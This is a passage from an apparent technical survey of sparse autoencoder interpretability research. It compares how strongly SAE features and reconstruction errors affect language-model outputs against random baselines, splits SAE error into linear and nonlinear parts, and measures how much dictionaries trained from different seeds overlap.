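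Contrary to Lee and Heimersheim's expectation, these SAEs did not find more influential features. They compared three SAEs with similar L0s: an ordinary SAE (30.9), an end-to-end SAE (27.5) and an e2e+ds SAE (31.4). Features from the plain end-to-end SAE had the smallest effect. Features from the ordinary SAE had a larger effect than those from the e2e+ds SAE for short pushes, but the gap narrowed as the pushes grew. Lee and Heimersheim warn that comparing SAEs at similar L0s may not be fair, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at a given L0.

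They hypothesize that end-to-end features are more isotropic. An ordinary SAE has to reproduce the activation, which pulls its features toward the dimensions where activations vary, while an end-to-end SAE only has to reproduce the model's output. Lee suggests that the end-to-end SAE lowers the KL divergence by using parts of the space that activations do not normally occupy. He considers this a possible flaw in the method, and he and Heimersheim leave open how far it applies to the e2e+ds version.

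For example, suppose that half of a decoder vector's squared length lies in dimensions that don't affect later layers. In a matched-length test, a push of length 10 along this vector would have the same effect as a push of length 7.1 along its useful component alone. End-to-end training doesn't penalize the unused component, but that component takes up part of the push's length. If this explanation is right, end-to-end features may still contain directions that the model uses, mixed with components that it doesn't.

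### Evidence from gradients

Perturbations of finite size can cross thresholds and push activations outside their normal range. A gradient measures how steeply the loss changes for a very small movement. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) computed this slope in GPT-2 along differences between real activations, and along both isotropic and covariance-adjusted random directions. From layer 3 onward, the slope was significantly steeper along the real differences than along either kind of random direction. They inferred that a model's output is especially sensitive to small movements along its features.

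To get from activation differences to features, Olmo and colleagues assume that features are linear directions, which makes a difference between two activations a blend of many features. This comparison did not test SAE directions. Its result also seems to conflict with Lee and Heimersheim's finding that real and covariance-matched mixtures have almost the same effect at layer 6.

The conflict is more puzzling because real mixtures and covariance-matched mixtures should have the same average squared slope if the experimenter chooses them independently of the starting activation. That average depends only on the covariance of the directions, which is the same for both kinds of mixture before rescaling. A gap in the average absolute slope could come from a difference in shape between the two distributions, from rescaling vectors to a common length, or from a relation between the directions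 and the starting point. It could also come from a covariance estimate dominated by first tokens, if the loss happened to be insensitive to their shared direction. The result shows that covariance-adjusted directions are not a full substitute for real ones, but it does not by itself show that features are the reason.

Olmo and colleagues measured slopes along SAE features in a smaller analysis at layer 7. They divided each SAE's features into three groups by similarity to their nearest neighbour in the dictionary, and sampled 30 from each group. End-to-end features had a steeper average slope than ordinary TopK features in all three groups. The gap was under 2% for features with the most distant neighbours and 45% for those with the closest. Lee and Heimersheim found the opposite ranking for larger perturbations. The two studies used different SAEs and layers, but the disagreement is a reason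 not to treat "influence" as a single quantity. Olmo and colleagues also acknowledge that plateaus may make the loss so flat near an activation that its gradient is little help in predicting the effects of larger changes.

Their main proposal was an SAE that uses gradients to select its active features. Where a standard TopK SAE ranks latents by activation alone, the new version, which they call a g-SAE, ranks latent i by

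zᵢ(1 + β|vᵢ · ∇L|)

where ∇L is the gradient of the language model's loss and β sets how much the gradient counts. A latent with a modest activation can therefore displace a stronger one if removing it would change the loss more. The SAE still trains on reconstruction error.

To compare the two designs, Olmo and colleagues found the tokens that each feature direction promotes most strongly when read directly as output. They then pushed activations along the direction and measured how much probability those tokens gained. The average gain was more than five times as large for g-SAE features as for TopK features, but the most effective features in the two dictionaries were about equally strong. The g-SAE's average was higher mainly because fewer of its features had almost no effect on their tokens.

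Averages over a dictionary are hard to interpret partly because an ordinary SAE contains some directions that strongly influence the output and many that do little, so the average depends on the proportion of each. Choosing features by gradient raises the proportion of influential directions, but it removes the independent check that downstream effects provide for an SAE trained only on activations.

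### Larger models

Lindsey's model had four layers, and Lee and Heimersheim's comparison covers only GPT-2 small. Preliminary tests on larger models do not add evidence that SAE features are privileged. At early layers of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, activations usually have to rotate about as far toward an SAE feature as along a real mixture before later layers respond strongly. Contrastive directions, such as the one from English to Mandarin, need much smaller rotations. SAE features active on the prompt behave much like features picked at random from the dictionary.

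These results are compatible with the small advantage that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found for SAE features in Gemma-2-9B. Their test adjusts for how sensitive the model is to each direction, so two features can need perturbations as large as those for real mixtures and still lose some of their effect when blended. The contrastive results show that the method can detect unusually sensitive directions in these models, so the weak response to SAE features is not just a failure of the method.

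### Whether a feature has one effect

Even a feature with a strong effect may not have the same effect each time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, examined this in Gemma-2-2B using three SAEs with about 65,000 features each, trained on the residual stream after layer 12. They removed one active feature from the SAE's reconstruction and recorded the change in the model's logits, the scores it converts into next-token probabilities. They measured this change from the logits for the complete reconstruction rather than the original activation, so that reconstruction error would not be mistaken for the feature's effect.

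At the SAE's layer, removing a feature always moves the reconstruction along the same line, by a distance that depends on the feature's activation. The direction of the resulting logit change can still vary because later layers combine the feature with the rest of the context. Hoang and colleagues collected these logit changes for up to 64 contexts per feature and computed the average cosine similarity between pairs of changes. A high average means that removing the feature shifts the logits in a consistent direction. When the average was low, they looked for other patterns, such as a few separate clusters or a low-dimensional subspace.

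They studied two groups of features. Those in the first group help change which country the model associates with a city. Across the three SAEs, 10,632 of these features had at least eight usable contexts, but only 25 shifted the logits in one consistent direction. Between 14% and 36% of the features, depending on the SAE, had some low-dimensional structure, usually spread over several directions. The rest had diffuse effects or fitted none of the categories.

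The second group consisted of features active in nearly all prompts for tasks that depend on the context, such as copying a word, applying an invented rule or translating. Of these 239 features, 3 had a consistent direction. Hoang and colleagues suggest that this is because the effect of such features on the logits has to change with the prompt. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

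Features in the second group still mattered to the model's performance. Hoang and colleagues ablated all the selected features for a task at once, this time keeping the SAE's reconstruction error in place. They compared the damage with that from 20 control sets of other features, matched for number, firing frequency and average strength. Accuracy fell further with the selected features in all 12 combinations of task and SAE. The size of the difference varied widely:

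- In a task where the model had to find the label that the prompt assigned to a set of words, removing nine TopK features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while the control sets left it at 93.6% on average.
- In a copying task, removing five ReLU features left accuracy at 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls.

These controls are stricter than random directions in one respect, because the control features were also active and removing them also removed information. But since the controls come from the same dictionary, the experiment shows that some SAE features matter much more than others for a given task and does not test whether SAE directions matter more than directions outside the dictionary.

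Later layers could depend on a particular direction but use it differently in each context, so the rarity of consistent effects is not strong evidence against privileged directions. It is a reason not to treat a feature as a control with one predictable effect on the output. Judging whether 25 consistent features out of 10,632 is many or few would require running the same analysis on random directions.

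## Experiments on reconstruction errors

Replacing an activation x with its SAE reconstruction x̂ moves it along the error vector, x̂ − x. The reconstruction term in the SAE's loss depends only on the length of this vector. If SAE errors affect a language model's output more than other changes of the same length, their direction must be the cause. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors affect GPT-2 small's output much more than random changes of the same length, and he called the errors pathological.

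### Gurnee's experiment

Gurnee used residual-stream SAEs with 32 latents per dimension, or 24,576 in all, and about 2 million tokens of text. For each activation x, he measured the distance ε to its reconstruction x̂. He then ran the model with x̂ in place of x, ran it again with a random point at distance ε from x, and compared the two KL divergences. On average, the KL divergence for the reconstruction was 2.2 to 4.5 times that for the random point, depending on the layer, and the rise in cross-entropy loss differed by a similar factor. The reconstructions had higher KL values across the whole distribution, so the difference in averages was not due to a few extreme tokens.

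One possible cause was shrinkage, because an L1 penalty makes reconstructions too short. Gurnee gave x the length of x̂ without changing its direction, which had almost no effect on the output. This is unsurprising in GPT-2, where each layer normalises its input. Stretching x̂ to the length of x made the KL divergence slightly higher. Random vectors with the same cosine similarity to x as the reconstruction changed the output about as little as the original random points did, so the gap comes from the direction of the error.

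Another possibility was that SAE errors on neighbouring tokens are correlated and reinforce each other over a passage, unlike independent random vectors. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation at only token 32 in each of 16,000 passages and followed the effect over the next 16 tokens. All the effects became smaller, but the reconstruction still produced more than twice the KL divergence of the random point on tokens 32 and 33, with one exception at layer 11.

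He also drew 500 random points for a single token at layer 6 and compared their KL divergences with the reconstruction's, then repeated this for several tokens. Many reconstructions were close to the random average, but many others were far worse. The best predictor of a large gap at one layer was a large gap at other layers, which suggests that some tokens are hard for SAEs throughout the model. The gap did not correlate with token frequency, so these were not simply rare tokens.

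For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7, so in at least one layer the SAE error did slightly less damage than a random vector. Gurnee expected a smaller gap because replacing one layer's output is a much smaller change than replacing the whole residual stream.

### Three explanations

The SAE may leave out features that the model needs. Gurnee's example was a token's position in the text. GPT-2's position vectors span about 20 dimensions, so an SAE might need about 20 active features just to record position accurately, and a sparsity penalty discourages that. If omissions cause the damage, restoring the missing part of the activation should repair it.

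SAE errors differ from random vectors because they point partly against the activation. If no rescaling of the reconstruction x̂ would bring it closer to the activation x, then x̂ is orthogonal to the error x̂ − x, and the cosine between the error and x is −‖x̂ − x‖/‖x‖. For an error one-third as long as the activation, the cosine is −0.33, about nine times the typical magnitude for an isotropic random direction in 768 dimensions. An SAE error therefore removes part of the activation, as feature ablation does.

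A more favourable explanation, based on the theory of error correction, is that the SAE has found the model's true features but gets their strengths slightly wrong. Its errors then fall along a few directions that later layers use, whereas those layers filter out noise spread thinly over many features. If so, a high KL divergence is a sign that the dictionary is good. This explanation predicts that small changes to the strengths of active latents, with L0 held fixed, should also do more damage than random vectors of the same length.

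Gurnee also pointed out that if this account were correct, the reconstruction should nearly always do more damage than almost all of the 500 random points, and the random points should have similar effects to one another. Many reconstructions did not fit this pattern. Under the theory, the effect should also be weaker when errors are spread over many features. In the earlier worked example with a threshold of 2, an error divided equally among 50 inactive features must reach a length of about 14 to turn any of them on, which is at least as long as a random vector would need to be. Errors in features that are already active could still matter.

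The third explanation is that isotropic noise is an unfair comparison. Gurnee imagined activations that occupy 500 of 1,000 dimensions, in a model that mostly ignores the other 500. A random vector would put half its squared length into the ignored dimensions, while an SAE error would stay mostly in the occupied ones. For small perturbations, the random vector would therefore have about half the effect on KL divergence. By the same reasoning, a ratio of 4.5 would require the model to ignore about 78% of the dimensions. If this explanation is right, the gap should close once the random directions have the same spread as real activations.

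### Better baselines

Lee and Heimersheim repeated the test and confirmed that SAE reconstructions change GPT-2's predictions much more than isotropic vectors of the same length. They then replaced the isotropic vectors with their covariance-matched and real mixtures. At layer 6, reconstructions from SAEs with a range of L0 values produced nearly the same average KL divergence as the covariance-matched mixture. The mixtures generally matched the SAE's effect better than isotropic vectors did, but how closely they matched it varied considerably between layers. They concluded that the errors no longer seem pathologically large, but did not explain the variation between layers.

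This result favours the third explanation. It also weakens the argument from error correction, because errors along specially protected directions should do more damage than covariance-matched noise. The match at layer 6 was not guaranteed, because the earlier calculation that ties average effect to the spread of the directions assumes that the directions are independent of x, and SAE errors depend on x.

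However, equal averages do not show that SAE errors and mixtures affect the model in the same way, because two influences could be cancelling out. SAE errors remove information from x, which should make them more harmful than mixtures. But they may also have less of their length in the dimensions with the highest variance, because reconstructing those dimensions well reduces the training loss most. If the model is sensitive to those dimensions, this would make the errors less harmful. We can also infer little from the averages about the tokens on which Gurnee found unusually bad reconstructions.

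Lee and Heimersheim also pushed activations along the error direction at layer 6, over the same range of lengths as in their feature tests. For ordinary SAEs, the KL divergence stayed low at first and then rose roughly linearly, close to the curve for covariance-matched mixtures. Errors from SAEs with a lower L0 had a stronger effect at the same length, so sparser SAEs make errors in directions that affect the output more, in addition to any increase in length.

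With end-to-end SAEs, by contrast, perturbations along the error directions had little effect up to a length of about 50, after which the KL divergence rose sharply. Lee and Heimersheim expected the small initial effect because these SAEs combine large reconstruction errors with low KL divergence. End-to-end training leads the SAEs to leave errors where the model is least sensitive.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a finding by Braun and colleagues that, at one site in a model, the direction in which activations varied most had no functional effect after the first token of a text. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for this direction, while an end-to-end SAE used two. An SAE that reconstructs such a direction poorly can have a long error vector and still preserve the model's output. How much an error changes the output therefore depends on the SAE's training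 objective as well as on which features the model uses.

In another test on GPT-2, Giglemiani and colleagues pushed activations toward the SAE reconstruction of a second real activation, which put the reconstruction error at the end of the push instead of at the start. The output changed fastest only slightly later than when they pushed toward the real activation itself, at step 41.5 instead of 41.1 with fixed-length steps, and at step 53.3 instead of 51.6 when each push covered the full distance. They attribute the delay to lost information.

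### Linear and nonlinear error

Errors that do no more damage than realistic noise can still have structure. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) measured how much of the error a linear function of the original activation could predict. Their main experiments used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the linear functions on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000, skipping the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct those more easily.

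A linear function of the activation x should predict some errors easily. Suppose an SAE lacks one feature direction y, at right angles to all the others. The reconstruction then misses (y · x)y on every token, and a matrix that projects x onto y recovers this missing part exactly. Errors from activating the wrong latents change abruptly as x crosses a threshold, so a linear function predicts them poorly.

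Engels and colleagues scored their predictions with R², the share of variance explained. For the error vector, R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 across SAEs, which they summarise as about half the variance. Scores were lower for larger dictionaries and higher L0. The predictions captured more than shrinkage, because correcting for shrinkage alone would give a predicted error almost exactly along x, and its cosine similarity to x was only about 0.5.

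*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the scores behind "about half" average R² over the coordinates of the error vector, which is not the same as the share of its total variance explained. For example, if one coordinate has a variance of 100 and an R² of 0.9, and another has a variance of 1 and an R² of 0.1, the average R² is 0.5, but the prediction explains 89% of the total variance.

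The squared length of the error was easier to predict than its direction, and the R² for squared length was between 0.70 and 0.95. The abstract's figure of over 90% is near the top of this range. Except in the first few layers, the full activation predicted the error's length much better than the token's identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length or the model's loss did.

The error's length could be predictable because the error is a sum of sparse features. Suppose the SAE misses two features, y₁ and y₂, which are at right angles and, when present, always have strengths of 3 and 2. The dot product of x with the vector a = 3y₁ + 2y₂ then equals the squared length of the error, which is 9 when only the first feature is present, 4 when only the second is, and 13 when both are. Real features vary in strength and overlap, so the prediction would be less exact. A predictable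 length is consistent with errors containing many features the SAE has not learned, but does not prove it.

Engels and colleagues call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. They explain both by modeling an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense component that no small set of directions can capture. In this model, the SAE learns only the most common features and introduces mistakes in its reconstruction. They suggest that linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and the dense component, and nonlinear error mostly of the SAE's mistakes.

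They checked this method on artificial data with known components. They used SAE outputs in place of activations, left out some features, and added noise to the activations to imitate a dense component and to the reconstructions to imitate errors. Their estimates of the two kinds of noise correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. In a similar test with sums of random vectors, the method failed even without added noise. The method therefore depends on structure like that of SAE dictionaries, and nobody knows the true components of real activations. For this reason, according to the survey, what remains after a linear prediction is not necessarily purely nonlinear.

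### Differences between the two parts

In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant relative to the activations. In other layers the nonlinear part fell slightly. Larger SAEs also struggled on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the fraction of variance that an SAE with F latents leaves unexplained, which the survey gives as

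0.186 + 2.708 F^(−0.317)

The formula gives about 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. Its value never falls below 18.6%, but that limit is an extrapolation beyond the measured dictionaries.

Engels and colleagues then took an SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for linear error and 59% for nonlinear error. The researchers also had a language model write a description of each new feature and use it to predict when the feature would be active. These predictions were about five percentage points more accurate for the features found in linear error. Both results suggest that linear error contains more unlearned features, but the differences are modest for parts that supposedly have different origins.

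Linear and nonlinear error had even more similar effects on the language model. Engels and colleagues restored one part of the missing activation at a time and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Restoring each part recovered about as much performance as its size predicted, with perhaps slightly more for linear error. If unlearned features were unusually important to the model and concentrated in the linear part, restoring that part should have helped much more than restoring an equal amount of nonlinear error.

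Another experiment by Engels and colleagues bears on whether SAEs find the right directions but estimate their strengths badly. They kept each dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with a slower algorithm that searches for a better combination of the same directions at the same L0. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5%, and almost all of the reduction was in linear error. A better search might do more, but poor estimates of feature strength do not seem to be the main source of error in these SAEs. The result also raises a problem for their own account of nonlinear error. If this error came mostly from the encoder producing a poor combination of directions, a better combination should have reduced it.

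Medical SAEs give further evidence that linear error contains unlearned features. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical text and compared them with general-purpose SAEs. The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance, and in Gemma 2 9B their errors were harder to predict linearly, as we would expect if general-purpose SAEs leave out specialised features that medical SAEs can include. However, the variance left unexplained after the linear prediction was higher for the medical SAEs, so specialisation reduced linear error but not nonlinear error.

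### Larger models

Almost all direct comparisons of SAE errors with random vectors appear to use GPT-2 small. An informal replication also tested the attention and feedforward outputs of the first two layers of GPT-2 and Pythia-70M, an even smaller model. Random vectors had a very large effect at GPT-2's first attention layer, probably because that test used larger perturbations than Gurnee's. Engels and colleagues studied larger models, but did not test whether SAE errors do more damage than random vectors of the same length. They say Gurnee's effect disappears under better baselines, which overstates Lee and Heimersheim's result, since it varied so much between layers.

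The mixture baseline may also work poorly in some larger models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines models in which a few extremely large activation values make PC1 dominate the variance. Suppose PC1 carries 99% of the variance, and an SAE reconstructs it perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance. The SAE would explain 99.7% of the total variance, and its errors would have no component along PC1. A covariance-matched mixture would put about 99% of its squared length on PC1. Even at equal lengths, the SAE error and the mixture would test different parts of the model's input.

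A fairer control would take the SAE error from one token and add it to the activation at another. This preserves the typical length and spread of SAE errors while breaking the link between each error and its own activation. If an error does more damage on its own token, the extra damage comes from what it removes from that token's activation.

SAEs that explain similar amounts of total variance can also differ greatly in how well they preserve the model's behaviour. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, in models where PC1 dominates, SAEs corrected for this problem degraded the language model up to 44% less at the same sparsity. The survey describes a more direct example from a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues on proprietary models. They split vectors representing concepts into a part built from a few directions with a strong average effect on the output,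 and a remainder. The first part typically held only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. An SAE could therefore reconstruct over 90% of such a vector's variance and still lose most of its effect, though the experiment does not show that SAEs lose the influential part.

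### From errors to feature directions

Suppose an activation is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + u, where v₁ and v₂ are in the dictionary and u is not. If the SAE assigns the two features strengths z₁ and z₂, its error is

(z₁ − a₁)v₁ + (z₂ − a₂)v₂ − u

Only the first two terms lie along dictionary directions. The total effect of the error does not separate the damage caused by these terms from the damage caused by losing u, so a harmful error is weak evidence about whether v₁ and v₂ are special to the model.

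A large error does not show that the dictionary's directions are wrong either, because an SAE can contain the right direction for a feature and still fail to reconstruct it. The survey describes a toy experiment by Bal (2026) in which researchers knew the true features. They looked at 22 features that the dictionary matched with a cosine similarity above 0.9. For 2 of the 22, the corresponding latent in a well-trained dictionary never activated when the feature was present. In a degraded dictionary, this happened for up to 17.

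Reconstruction errors are better evidence about whether a dictionary is complete than about whether its features are privileged directions. Linear error that shrinks as dictionaries grow suggests that smaller SAEs miss structure that larger ones can represent. It does not show that the language model uses that structure, or that another SAE would divide it into the same features.

The most direct test of the favourable explanation is still to isolate coefficient errors. Researchers would start from an SAE reconstruction, slightly change the strengths of its active latents without turning any on or off, and compare the effect with that of random vectors that have the same length and covariance as those changes. If changing the latents did more damage, that would support the idea that dictionary directions matter individually. Researchers would also need to compare the changes with the same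 amount of noise along other directions that overlap with the activation as much as the latents' directions do, to control for the information removed.

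## How much independently trained dictionaries overlap

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared SAE features from two one-layer language models that differed only in their random seed. Each model had its own activation space, so the cosine similarity between their feature directions would have been meaningless. Instead, the researchers ran both models on the same text and looked for pairs of features that were active on the same tokens. Many features had a match in the other model, including one for Arabic script. This was early evidence that the features reflect something in the models and are not a by-product of one SAE.

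However, such matches may reflect only common patterns in the training text. Most later studies use a narrower test, keeping the language model fixed and retraining only the SAE. Both dictionaries then lie in the same space, so researchers can compare them direction by direction. Features should match more easily in this test because both SAEs are trained on identical activations.

### Matching two dictionaries

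Reordering the latents in an SAE doesn't change what it computes, so researchers comparing two dictionaries must first decide which feature in one to match with which feature in the other. They usually measure the similarity of two features by the cosine between their decoder vectors.

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in A with its most similar feature in B. The average cosine of these pairs is called the mean maximum cosine similarity. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) traces this measure to the first public report on SAE interpretability, from 2022. A weakness of nearest-neighbour matching is that it can pair several features in A with the same feature in B. One-to-one matching avoids this by using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are near-duplicates with cosines of 0.95 and 0.90 to b₁, and both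 have a cosine of 0.2 to the only other feature, b₂. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both with b₁ and finds two matches above 0.7, while one-to-one matching pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, so it finds only one.

The choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching makes little difference in real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same fraction of shared features with either method, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods' sets of matched features overlapped by 97.8%. However, one-to-one matching takes much more time and memory. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, needed eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory to match 131,072 latents.

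The definition of a match matters more. Every latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, as well as a decoder vector. Paulo and Belrose compute one matching from the encoders and another from the decoders. They count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. They based this threshold on their data. According to an earlier EleutherAI blog post, it excluded over 99% of the latents on which the two matchings disagreed. Gerasimov and colleagues apply the same threshold to decoder vectors alone.

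Measured overlap can be much lower when the encoders must agree as well as the decoders. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and found that 48% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed when the encoders also had to agree.

Some studies report an average similarity instead of a sharing rate. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one pairing π:

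(1/F) max over π of Σᵢ |vᵢ · v′_π(i)|

where v and v′ are the unit decoder vectors of the two SAEs. A score of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.80, so that all features pass the threshold. It could also mean that 70% of pairs are identical and the other 30% have a cosine of 0.33, in which case only 70% pass.

### How far 0.7 is from chance

For the best match in a random dictionary, the earlier formula for the largest of many random cosines gives a cosine similarity of about 0.16 for the Pythia-160M SAEs discussed below and about 0.08 for the Llama 3 8B SAEs. Both values are far below the threshold.

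The margin over chance is narrower in small models. Liu derived the chance level for random dictionaries in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* and found that it came within 0.03% of measured baselines in 128 to 1,024 dimensions. Liu's results imply a chance level of about 0.30 for a 128-dimensional transformer. An average similarity of 0.4 would be only modestly above chance in that model but far above it in Llama.

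Pairs that fail the threshold may still be related. Where the encoder and decoder matchings differed in Pythia-160M, the average similarity was 0.33, about twice the level expected by chance for directions spread evenly across all dimensions. The two dictionaries may partly agree on these features, or the features may be concentrated in fewer dimensions. Random directions confined to somewhat under 200 dimensions would have the same average similarity.

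### Overlap between pairs of SAEs

For their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. They trained each SAE on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the initial weights. Two such SAEs shared 42% of their features. The earlier blog post gave 53% for this setup, and the paper does not explain the change. The similarities formed one high and one low cluster, so the sharing rate depends less on the exact threshold than it would if they were spread evenly.

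They then trained seven more SAEs. On average, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each comparison, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, would have been unmatched. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The unmatched share fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would never have a counterpart.

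The lowest headline figure comes from Llama 3 8B, where two SAEs with 131,072 latents on a feedforward layer shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose varied several other factors:

- **Dictionary size.** Larger dictionaries overlapped less in Pythia-160M.
- **Active latents.** Allowing more latents per token also reduced overlap.
- **Layer.** Overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.
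- **Model and site.** In GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small model, SAEs on feedforward outputs overlapped more than SAEs on the residual stream. In Pythia they did not.
- **Training objective.** In GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

The Llama result cannot be attributed to the size of the language model alone. Paulo and Belrose kept the ratio of latents to dimensions constant across models, so the Llama SAEs also had the largest dictionaries. They were also trained on different text from the other SAEs.

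The training objective helps explain why earlier studies found more overlap. They reported that over 90% of latents in GPT-2 were shared between seeds, but they used smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty. TopK later became common because it reconstructs activations better at a given sparsity, and disagreement between seeds increased as its use spread.

### Whether unshared features are interpretable

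Many unshared features still have a clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature from text that activated it, then tested how well the model could use the description to tell activating text from other text. Guessing would score 0.5, and the average was 0.72. Features that appeared in more SAEs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one SAE also scored well.

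One latent, for example, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters embedded in longer words, and its description scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose chose such examples for their contrast, so they do not show what is typical. A single training run can miss features that people would find useful, and a convincing description of a feature does not show that another run will find it.

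The most frequently active latents tended to have counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and the least frequently active tended to have none. But a significant number of latents with no counterparts were active more often than the average latent with counterparts in all eight.

### Reappearance across 96 runs

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how often each individual feature recurs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. The SAEs again differed only in their initial weights. For each feature in one reference SAE, the reappearance rate is

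p̂ᵢ = (number of the other 95 SAEs with a match for feature i) / 95

where a match is any decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

Features reappeared in about 75% of runs on average. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. The other 38% fell between the two cut-offs, and they must have reappeared in roughly 60% of runs on average to produce the overall mean. This middle group is more than a third of the dictionary, although Gerasimov and colleagues describe it as relatively small because the distribution has a large peak near 100% and a smaller one near zero.

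Features that recur (stable features) also tend to differ in kind from those that don't (unstable features). Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. Unstable features more often respond to fragments of spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro", while stable ones more often respond to constructions such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. GPT-5 sorted features into the two groups with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

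### Why 75% and 30% are compatible

The mean reappearance rate of 0.75 is also a sharing rate, because it is the fraction of features with a match in another SAE, averaged over 95 comparisons. So it does differ from the 30% figure, but the two studies measured different things in different SAEs.

The 30% figure counts a feature as shared only if the encoder and decoder matchings agree, whereas the 75% figure counts any feature with a similar decoder vector. The stricter rule can only lower the count. The Llama dictionaries were also eight times as large, and larger dictionaries overlapped less in the Pythia tests. The models, layers and training text differed too. The GPT-2 SAEs read the residual stream, which may have narrowed the gap, because Paulo and Belrose found less overlap there than on feedforward outputs in GPT-2. The matching algorithm can explain almost none of the gap, since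 nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching give nearly the same results.

Measuring how much each factor contributes would require applying both rules to both sets of SAEs. The 42% result for Pythia-160M is a somewhat closer comparison because that model and GPT-2 small both have 768 dimensions, but the Pythia dictionaries were still twice as large and were compared under the strict rule.

The effect of dictionary size varies between models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that enlarging the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised the share of unstable features from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but lowered it from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2. In GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, features were generally more stable in deeper layers.

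### L1 penalties and TopK

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared SAE designs at the same GPT-2 layer, with 16,384 latents in each:

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
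| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 penalty gave by far the most reproducible features but the worst reconstruction. Reproducibility did not depend on reconstruction quality alone, since JumpReLU with 93 active latents explained as much variance as TopK with 80 but had a third as many unstable features.

Song and colleagues reach the opposite ranking, with TopK SAEs ahead of ReLU SAEs. In synthetic data with 16 known features in 8 dimensions, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. They also report an average similarity of about 0.80 between TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations, and conclude that suitable design and training can make SAEs highly consistent. Brzozowski and Chung note the conflict and cite a possible explanation from Paulo and Belrose, that the studies had different proportions of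 dead latents, which never activate. Dead latents stay close to their random starting points, so counting them lowers the measured agreement.

The value of 0.80 shows that low overlap is not a fixed property of SAEs, but it does not refute a sharing rate of 42%, because it is an average over decoder vectors, ignores the encoders and comes from settings chosen to favour consistency. The synthetic result also depends on favourable conditions, since the SAE had exactly as many latents as there were true features and the correct number active on each example. Nobody knows either number for real activations.

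### Longer training

Independently trained dictionaries disagree partly because training stops too early. Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (20 passes through the training data), when the dictionaries matched each other no better than random ones. For TopK SAEs, agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at an average similarity of 0.73, or 2.44 times chance.

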